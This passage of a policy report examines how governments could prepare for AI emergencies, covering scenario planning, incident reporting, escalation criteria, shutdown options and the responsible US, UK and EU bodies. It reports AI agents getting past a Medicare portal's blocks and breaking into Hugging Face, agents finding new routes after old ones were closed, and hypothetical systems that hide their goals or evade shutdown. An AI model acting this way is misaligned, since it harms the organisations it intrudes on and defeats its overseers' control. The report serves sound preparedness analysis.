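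The incidents of summer 2026 were less severe than the scenarios, and OpenAI and the AI Security Institute ended theirs by stopping the runs. The scenarios are harder to handle partly because the team preferred severe ones. The finding may well hold for a system that has spread across many companies and countries, but it doesn't show that a government with six of the 12 capabilities would be helpless in a smaller crisis.

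### What Britain already does

Britain could use such a method in its National Capabilities Assessment. According to the UK Government, officials used the assessment in 2026 to test all 23 of the government's response capabilities against its reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, they also set up a "red team" to look for weaknesses in the assessment. The government says it is addressing the "systemic findings" but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities were weak.

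Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment Britain's only active means of preparing for a sudden AI crisis. The assessment is limited as long as the register treats AI as a chronic risk, because officials measure their capabilities against scenarios for other emergencies. They may learn whether Britain could restore power after a cyber attack, but not whether it could find and stop the AI model behind the attack.

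*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five possible worlds, which differ in how fast AI advances, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate. The office gives no likelihoods and assumes no new British policies, so that departments can test their plans against each world. Its first set of scenarios dates from 2023. The office rewrote them within three years because AI had changed so much, whereas the American planning scenarios had no such revision.

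The AI Security Institute's tests have removed much of the doubt about whether models can break into networks, though not about how AI will develop by 2030. The office's claim that collecting more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty is therefore too strong.

The table considers one plan, an order to switch off computers running an escaped model, in each of the five worlds. The last column is an inference from the office's descriptions.

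| World in 2030 | AI progress | Security | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI sometimes surprises its operators, with limited harm | The government rarely needs it |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Rogue systems sometimes evade shutdown | Open models and many suppliers give copies more places to run |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Systems are mostly secure, and allies share safety standards | Allies can help with machines abroad |
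| Transformation Economy | Continues | Systems are generally secure, but serious misuse persists | Britain relies on two American developers and on data centres in Europe |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems | Officials may not know that they need to act |

The plan works best in Augmented Growth, the least dangerous scenario. The government would need it most in Open Frontier and Take-Off, but it works worst there. Open Frontier also shows that slower progress wouldn't remove the need to contain rogue systems.

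The office describes whole societies, not emergencies, and doesn't list what the government must be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues offer their method to fill that gap.

### Whether the scenarios hide a forecast

A list of scenarios can act as a forecast even without assigned probabilities. If 12 of the 15 scenarios are terrorist attacks, the effect on the ranking is much the same as explicitly judging that terrorism accounts for four fifths of the danger.

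Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of their list becomes an "implicit weighting". They argue that explicit weights would bring back the forecasting problem they want to avoid, and that their three choices for each class at least make the bias visible. Someone who disagrees can try other choices.

The bias remains even when it is visible. Because the method covers every combination, half of the loss-of-control scenarios are meant to involve AI that has already improved itself. That half counts as much as the other, even if an official thinks self-improvement is very unlikely. Suppose one capability helps in all four scenarios with self-improvement and none of the four without it, while another helps in two of each. Both score 50%, but only the second is much use to this official. Reporting scores for the two halves separately would show the difference without requiring a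 forecast.

The team compared its scenarios with the government's five worlds and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of them. But most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the list is weighted towards fast progress. The comparison was only a first attempt, and the same team had chosen the scenarios.

### When to spend

The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should pay for it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they left the question of timing out deliberately. They also say their scores are too coarse for dividing up a budget.

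Davis's version of capability-based planning included costs. In one made-up example, he rated the armed forces' baseline effectiveness at 5 out of 10. A $50 million package of small bombs raised it to 6.2, while a $2 billion communications package raised it to 7. The bombs ranked far higher because they cost so little. Officials could add a cost column to the AI ratings to help them decide what to buy first.

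Whether to buy now or wait depends on the likelihood of a crisis in the meantime as well as on costs, so capability-based planning reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it.

Timing hardly matters for preparations that cost little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and check which contacts they have at AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Governments could delay building more expensive capabilities until they see agreed signs that the danger is growing. The team recommends such "signposts" for reviewing its scenarios, and AI developers use a similar approach when they promise specific precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But governments can disagree about whether a sign has appeared, as the team notes of thresholds in climate negotiations. The signs must also appear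 early enough: if a capability takes three years to build, governments need a sign at least three years before the crisis.

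## Warning, incident reporting and emergency response

A government can act on a sign of danger only if someone notices it and tells an office that can respond. An AI emergency would pass through six stages: detection, reporting, assessment, escalation, containment and recovery. A delay at one stage leaves less time for those that follow. An Australian incident in 2026 shows how much time can be lost before any official knows that something is wrong.

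### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got round the blocks by making the server carry out instructions without an account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

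The delays were more serious than the damage, which was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
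| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

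OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and about another 29 to report it. The total in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* is one day longer because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

### Detection

To detect an incident early, a developer has to record what its agents do and check the records while the agents are still running. OpenAI had the records, but its staff found the Medicare break-in only through a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Services Australia apparently did not notice the break-in. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have found it much later or not at all.

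*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers how the US government could learn of dangers from AI sooner. It examines three emergency scenarios: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, a developer's new system speeds up AI research tenfold, and tests suggest that it may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's network. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

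One set of proposals included regular government interviews with AI developers' staff and a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also included inspectors stationed inside the companies, like those nuclear regulators keep at power plants, and a government unit to forecast dangerous AI abilities and alert the president's security advisers. When these proposals were made, the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

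Interviews and hotlines work only when an employee already knows something. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of trouble in May 2026, so an interviewer might have heard about them weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare break-in until the review, so only a search of the logs would have revealed it. An inspector could have asked for that search, but governments still have little access of this kind. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

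Inspectors would also need to know which warning signs to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven, including scheming, manipulation and deception. The Medicare agent apparently used none of these three. It got around a barrier it met during an ordinary research task, so inspectors searching for scheming might have missed it.

### Reporting

A reporting duty needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and someone to receive the report. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed all three for the United States, using nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as models. He chose these fields because their worst cases can kill thousands of people within months. Aviation meets that criterion only because Ortega counts the attacks of 11 September 2001, since the deadliest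 aviation accident killed 583 people.

Under one proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. For example, the developer might argue that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit weaknesses in software. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could then coordinate an emergency response.

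If OpenAI had promised in such a case that its agents would not enter other people's computers without permission, the Medicare break-in would have counted. A 24-hour deadline would then have required a report by 13 August, four weeks before the actual one. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, and this agent was internal. He notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. Even then, the deadline would start only on discovery, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Developers would also have a reason to make vague claims, because those are hard to weaken.

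The AI reporting duties now in force probably wouldn't have shortened the interval. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the two best-known laws. The European Union's AI Act generally requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California's law, SB 53, also requires harm in most cases. Its one clear exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the Medicare agent got around the controls on an Australian website. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and a US task force is still drafting federal rules. Even if one of these laws had applied, the report would have gone to officials in Europe or the United States, who would then have had to tell Australia.

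OpenAI published its own reporting policy on 16 September. The company promises public notice within six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and within 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect another organisation are the ones outsiders most need to hear about, but they go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible".

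The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am at an address for public tip-offs, which also received hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved it, and noted that "we will get asked when they were advised". A named contact with a telephone would cost very little and would have saved at least a day.

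### Assessment

Officials then have to work out what happened by examining both the damaged computers and the AI system that damaged them. Services Australia could examine only the computers. Its staff began testing whether the weakness was real on Monday 14 September, confirmed it the next day and took the portal offline that evening. They depended on OpenAI to explain the agent's behaviour, and on 17 September Australian officials arranged a call with its security team in San Francisco for 22 September.

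Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the developer can see what its model did but often not the harm that followed, while the victims can see the harm but not the cause. Developers also have the least reason to report, so the team favours compulsory reporting. The agency also needs access to the model and its records. Ortega would let investigators test the model and inspect some of its internal workings.

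Finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with the US intelligence agencies. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, stating what to do with the system during the investigation. The staff on duty would then not have to choose between leaving a suspect system running and shutting down a service that people rely on.

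Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low" and told its minister that the incident had no regulatory implications. The rating was fair for a statistics portal, but it did not account for the agent's behavior. An agent that breaks into a server because a website refuses its request might also break into a hospital's systems.

### Escalation

Escalation means passing an incident to people with more authority. Ministers will start to ignore the reports if the threshold for escalation is too low, and will hear about incidents too late if it is too high. Gomez and colleagues built a test from eight criteria to decide which incidents need an international response. Officials go through the criteria in order and reach one of three results: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". The last column of the table applies the criteria to the Medicare case as an illustration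 and is not the team's own judgement.

| Criterion | What officials decide | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Whether AI helped to cause the incident | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes it, as with some military uses | Not excluded |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone took a model's weights, or the developer lost control | Arguable |
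| 4. Pattern | Whether it shares a cause with other recent incidents, so that officials should assess them together | Yes, with Hugging Face |
| 5. Harm | Whether it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") | Far below level 4 |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it requires other countries' help | Yes, but only to get information |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | No |
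| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrow escape revealed a weakness that other systems share | Yes |

Under the third criterion, officials escalate at once if they decide that OpenAI lost control of its agent, however little harm the agent did. Otherwise, they treat the case as an alert. Gomez and colleagues classified a similar case as an alert, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. An alert would have been enough in Australia, where the main failure was that the right people did not know.

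The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Such a rule makes sense when there is little time to act, the likely harm is severe and permanent, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. All three conditions hold when a model has given someone real help with a biological weapon, even if nobody is ill yet.

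The team tried the criteria on ten cases, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Some of these decisions look debatable. The team directly escalated a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, although espionage doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions for direct escalation. It escalated two other cases, one about sexualised deepfakes and one about psychological harm to chatbot users, because of their combined severity across categories of harm, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might decide differently.

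The criteria follow laws that exclude military systems, so the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets was one of the discarded cases. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship would be excluded for the same reason. Armed forces therefore need their own procedure for escalating AI errors, linked to the civilian one for cases where military and civilian users have the same model.

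Gomez and colleagues also criticize current law for judging incidents one at a time and setting poor thresholds. California's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a breach that hurts 10,000 people less severely can fall below both. European financial rules are easier to trigger. Their criteria include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or disrupts service for more than 24 hours, and banks must add together incidents that share a cause. For ongoing harms, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental illness, the team suggests escalating when the rate of harm rises abnormally. This approach could also help with agents that overstep their instructions, if developers counted how often that happened.

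Britain already has a scale for cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant" in its 2025 review, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Officials could use that scale if an AI agent broke into a network. It is less suited to an incident in which a model helps someone make a pathogen, because that doesn't involve an attack on a computer.

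### Containment

Three plans published since September 2025 deal with different parts of the response. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Whittaker, summarises work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on how ready the United Kingdom was for incidents such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The think tank's 34 proposals would let the government demand information from AI companies and cut off access to a model. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. These are mainly tasks for ministers and civil servants, not for the armed forces. The think tank hoped an AI bill would include its proposals, but the government's update on AI a year later listed no bill on frontier models.

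In RAND's October 2025 outline, Boudreaux and colleagues argue for starting to plan for loss of control. Gruetzemacher describes the outline as concentrating on the institutions and rules that have to be in place before anyone decides what to ask of soldiers.

Gruetzemacher's own paper, from May 2026, covers the shutdown itself in the most detail. For accidents, such as trading programs that trigger one another, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls or shut down an overheating reactor. Regulators and companies can install these now, and they are designed to reset quickly. For a system that resists control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which national security leaders must authorize. Each step stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

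Gruetzemacher acknowledges that officials may not know at first which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, but they still found new routes after staff closed the old ones. A circuit-breaker that resets too soon would let such agents continue.

The table lists the main ways to shut down an AI system. The costs listed for the wider shutdowns are from Gruetzemacher, and the other entries are partly inferred.

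| Option | Who would probably act | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to one model | Its developer, perhaps on a minister's order | Customers lose a service |
| Close one data centre | Its owner | Firms and public bodies that use it lose computing |
| Close many data centres | National authorities and cloud companies | Widespread failure of online services |
| Divide or shut down networks | National authorities and network operators | Severe shortages of goods if it lasts for days |
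| Switch off electricity | The head of government and grid operators | Medical care, food and water fail, for billions of people in the worst case |
| Disable electronics with a nuclear explosion at high altitude | The armed forces | Probably as bad as a power shutdown, and much harder to reverse |

Only the last option clearly requires the armed forces. For the rest, a government mostly needs legal powers over companies, along with people who can use those powers at short notice.

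Gruetzemacher suggests ordering a shutdown once an incident's damage exceeds roughly what the shutdown itself would cause. This could be too late if the damage is growing fast. Suppose a shutdown costs $20 billion, and total damage is $1 billion on the first day and doubles daily. Damage passes $20 billion on the sixth day, when it reaches $32 billion, and the shutdown brings the total to $52 billion. A shutdown on the third day would have kept the total to $24 billion.

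On the third day, nobody can be sure that the doubling will continue. If the incident ended that day without a shutdown, the total would be only $4 billion. With these invented figures, the early shutdown is cheaper on average if the chance of continued doubling is above about 42%. Officials would have to judge that chance with incomplete information, so it would help to decide in advance how much certainty they need for each kind of shutdown.

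### Recovery

Before restoring services, officials need to make sure that the AI system can't start again. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that divides its weights among thousands of home computers and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when reports suggest the shutdown is ending. No known system has done this. He recommends that data centres restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them, which would be sensible after any serious intrusion.

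A country's recovery depends largely on what it has stored or repaired beforehand. Gruetzemacher gives the highest priority to food, medicines and electricity. He thinks leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can live through it. Researchers have studied how to feed populations after a global disaster, but he says no state has acted on their work. Armed forces could help with transport, generators and communications, as they often do after floods.

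Recovery also includes preventing a repeat. In American aviation, one body investigates accidents and another makes the rules, and the lessons apply to every airline. Ortega wants the same for AI, so that after an incident at one company, the government could require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. Australia has so far started a forensic investigation, set up a taskforce to review its procedures, and asked officials to move the portal's data to a newer system. These steps deal with the Australian side but give Australia no power over how an American company tests its agents.

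### What exercises have found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that rehearsed the top level of an American response. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and had to recommend what the government should do in a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. Their priorities for preparation were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written beforehand. The first and last priorities suggest that the discussion slowed down when players had to choose a response without knowing what they were facing or having a plan to start from.

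Crimson Contagion, a much larger exercise in 2019, simulated an influenza pandemic but tested arrangements that an AI emergency would also need. Nineteen US federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists brought back a new virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Federal officials were confused about which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get equipment. COVID-19 arrived within months, before the government had fixed these problems, so an exercise is of little use unless someone acts on the results.

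*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges how well governments can respond partly by whether they hold exercises with AI scenarios and whether they have handled a real AI incident since 2024. Australia meets the second criterion because of the Medicare case, which shows that the criterion measures experience more than speed.

### If the failure is fast or global

These plans arguably assume a failure slow enough for officials to discuss and local enough for one government to reach. Australia needed five days to take a single portal offline after OpenAI's email. That procedure would not work against a system that spread to computers in many countries within hours, and Gruetzemacher accepts that some failures could happen too fast for humans to decide how to respond.

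RAND's Michael Vermeer studied ways to stop an AI system that had already spread around the world, including an internet shutdown, high-altitude nuclear explosions and special-purpose AI programs. One such program would hunt down the rogue system, while another, which he calls "digital vermin", would compete with it for computing power. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that a hunting program could itself escape control. Acting alone and at short notice would be risky and probably not enough.

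The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* expects people to lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly". If this is right, smaller incidents will come first, and a government that collects reports of them will have some warning. The signs that OpenAI missed in May and June fit this pattern. But one company's experience is weak evidence for how a much more capable system would behave, and the sudden loss of control could still happen too fast to stop.

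The most useful preparations for a fast failure are therefore those that need no decision while it is happening. Automatic circuit-breakers can act before ministers know about the failure. Gruetzemacher also suggests robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission, and power stations that two people must restart in person. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that states draft AI treaties in advance and keep them ready to sign, as they already do in fields such as arms control and finance. A draft could save days of negotiation over shutting down data centres in several countries, though it would not stop a system that spreads in an hour.

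None of these measures would defeat an AI system that people had no physical means of stopping. Stocks of food, medicine and fuel would still help in any lesser disaster, including one caused by the government's own shutdown order.

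## Which institutions are responsible

Someone has to receive incident reports, order shutdowns and stock supplies. Several American bodies took on responsibility for parts of AI risk during 2026, but none of the year's main directives puts one office in charge of an AI emergency from the first warning to recovery. Britain has a testing institute that can't give orders to companies. The European Union has a regulator that can fine them, but its remit doesn't include national security.

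### The June order and the National Security Agency

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in judging new models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. The order gave it 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

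Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets that threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners jointly with officials. This would let the operators of important systems look for weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

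All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but probably not to design new ones, since Britain's AI Security Institute needed five months to build its hardest simulated network.

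The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The scheme is also designed around planned releases, so it is poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally, such as those OpenAI was using when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Because the threshold is classified, the government can widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. One reason for secrecy is that published tests could show an attacker which abilities most worry the government. But developers need to know what they are volunteering for. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the day of their briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on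 public release of its AI framework*.

### The memorandum on the government's own AI

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum to the security agencies, on 5 June. It mainly concerns the AI that those agencies use themselves, and the White House sets out four pillars:

- Adoption: giving staff the most advanced models quickly.
- Adaptation: fitting commercial or open-source systems to the agencies' work.
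- Assurance: making sure that systems are reliable, secure and under control.
- Accountability: holding commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This standard is useful because officials could test it, for instance by ordering a system to stop mid-task and timing how long it takes. But the agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. So if a developer discovers a dangerous fault at night, the agency needs someone on duty who understands the warning and has the authority to act on it.

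The public text also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. It never uses the term again, so it does not assign this work to any agency. The definition focuses on damage to an AI system and could miss damage done by one. It might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI's agents were performing well when they carried it out. The false report about the Chinese ship fits the definition better because a chatbot had malfunctioned.

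Trump set deadlines of 3 September for a classified annex and a new policy on autonomous weapons, and 3 October for common testing methods and a joint strategy on managing AI risk. The annex may assign duties that the public can't see.

### What the 2024 memorandum required

NSPM-11 replaced an order that dealt much more directly with catastrophic risk. That order, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for AI developers. If companies agreed, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could behave harmfully when acting alone.

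| Subject | 2024 memorandum | 2026 memorandum, public text |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Civilian tests of commercial models, and a plan for classified ones | No such tests |
| Nuclear weapons | The Energy Department tests models | No such tests |
| Cyber attacks | The NSA develops classified tests of models | Security rules for the agencies' own AI; the June order covers commercial models |
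| Loss of control | Tests for harmful autonomous behaviour | Agencies' own systems must be steerable and controllable |
| Findings on dangerous abilities | Reports to the president at least once a year | No regular report |
| Health officials among the addressees | The health secretary and the pandemic office's director | None |

The first tests were due in April 2025 and the first reports in July, both after Biden left office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum calls the old one "outdated" and says it burdened the agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

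Outside experts disagree about how much has changed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two June directives as a turn towards caution after a year in which the administration had mostly removed restrictions. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on defence policy, finds more continuity than change, especially in the principle that people remain responsible for military AI. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, stresses that the government has moved testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies and made safety a condition of their contracts.

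Horowitz's view is convincing for the military's own systems. The change is larger for commercial models, because there is no longer a presidential instruction to test whether they can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The tests may well continue, since Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began before Biden's memorandum. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also kept the civilian institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as an evaluator of security risks. But officials can let a task in a plan lapse more easily than one with a deadline and an annual report to the president.

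### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump said the force would also consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

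Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cyber security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The Force's remit therefore includes subjects that the June order left out. Its planning also covers energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services.

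Clayton's first priority is an incident-reporting system, which Michael will build. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should compel laboratories to report. The Force's first case shows why such a requirement might be needed. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton said the government had told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

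He described the government as "the cop on the beat", but the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The Force can demand explanations in public, and Ferguson's commission can take companies to court under existing consumer law, but so far the Force has mainly given advice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would be a public relations exercise.

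It may be too early to judge the temporary body, since the recommendations aren't due until February. Because its members are very senior, it can settle disputes between departments that a permanent office might argue over for years. But it is poorly suited to running an emergency, because its leaders all have other full-time jobs and Michael, who will receive the bad news about AI, also leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt it faster.

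### The White House accord

The Force also has to turn a voluntary accord into commitments that officials can check. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord.

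On 3 December the Force met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company was to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it would check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

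These promises address the summer's failures more directly than either June directive does. An auditor who had looked at OpenAI's records in June might have asked why agents were leaving one another messages. However, each company hires its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for a missed date. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six, so the accord would provide limited help if an escaped model were running on rented computers.

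### The Justice Department and the Pentagon committee

The Justice Department has its own task force, set up by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and lawsuits that involve AI, recommends which cases to prioritise, and acts as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FBI and the department's National Security Division take part.

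Prosecutors are well placed to deal with misuse. The June order had already directed them to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. They can do less about loss of control, because the main American law on computer crime generally requires intent to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. The task force will also advise on new laws, but it has been instructed to favour laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

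The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up another body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The act names the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its leaders. The committee is to prepare policy on AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and is due to close at the end of that year.

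Few other American bodies are legally required to consider systems that don't exist yet. But the committee deals with the Pentagon's own policy, so an accident at a private laboratory is at the edge of its remit. Its basis in statute is still an advantage, because only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas another president revoked Biden's memorandum in less than 20 months. For this reason, Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence law, along with money for independent testing.

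### Britain's institute and the question of who leads

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is still a research body within the science department, not a security service, and it still tests models for loss of control as well as misuse.

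The institute can advise ministers and publish its findings, as it did after its tests of OpenAI's models on simulated networks. It isn't a regulator, so it depends on companies for early access and can't order them to delay a release or stop a model. It also has no duty to manage an emergency.

The institution leading the response to a crisis would depend on what the AI had done. The National Cyber Security Centre would handle the technical response to a serious intrusion, and the health department would lead on an epidemic even if a model had helped to start it. The science minister named no lead body for loss of control, which leaves a gap. If a crisis grew, the Cabinet Office could take over through the emergency committee, COBR. Ministers could remove much of the doubt by publicly naming the science department as the lead for loss of control and giving it a duty officer.

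### The European Union and NATO

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers over developers than the American or British institute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

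However, the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and member states remain responsible for their own security. The AI Office could require an American developer to fix a dangerous model sold in Europe. But it has no intelligence service to tell it what a foreign army is building and no emergency teams, so it works best before a disaster.

NATO has a smaller role. It has principles for its members' military use of AI, including that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, but it has no authority over AI companies. After a disaster caused by AI, its coordination centre could match a country's request for generators or field hospitals with offers from allies, as it already does after earthquakes and floods.

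### Money and staff

Public spending on AI testing has been tiny beside spending on nuclear security and biodefence. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Body or programme | Funding | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
| NNSA work against the spread of nuclear weapons and materials | $2.6 billion | Fiscal year 2024 |
| BARDA, the US agency that funds vaccines and drugs for health emergencies | $1 billion | Fiscal year 2024 |
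| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2025 |
| UK biological security, all departments | £1.5 billion a year | 2023 |

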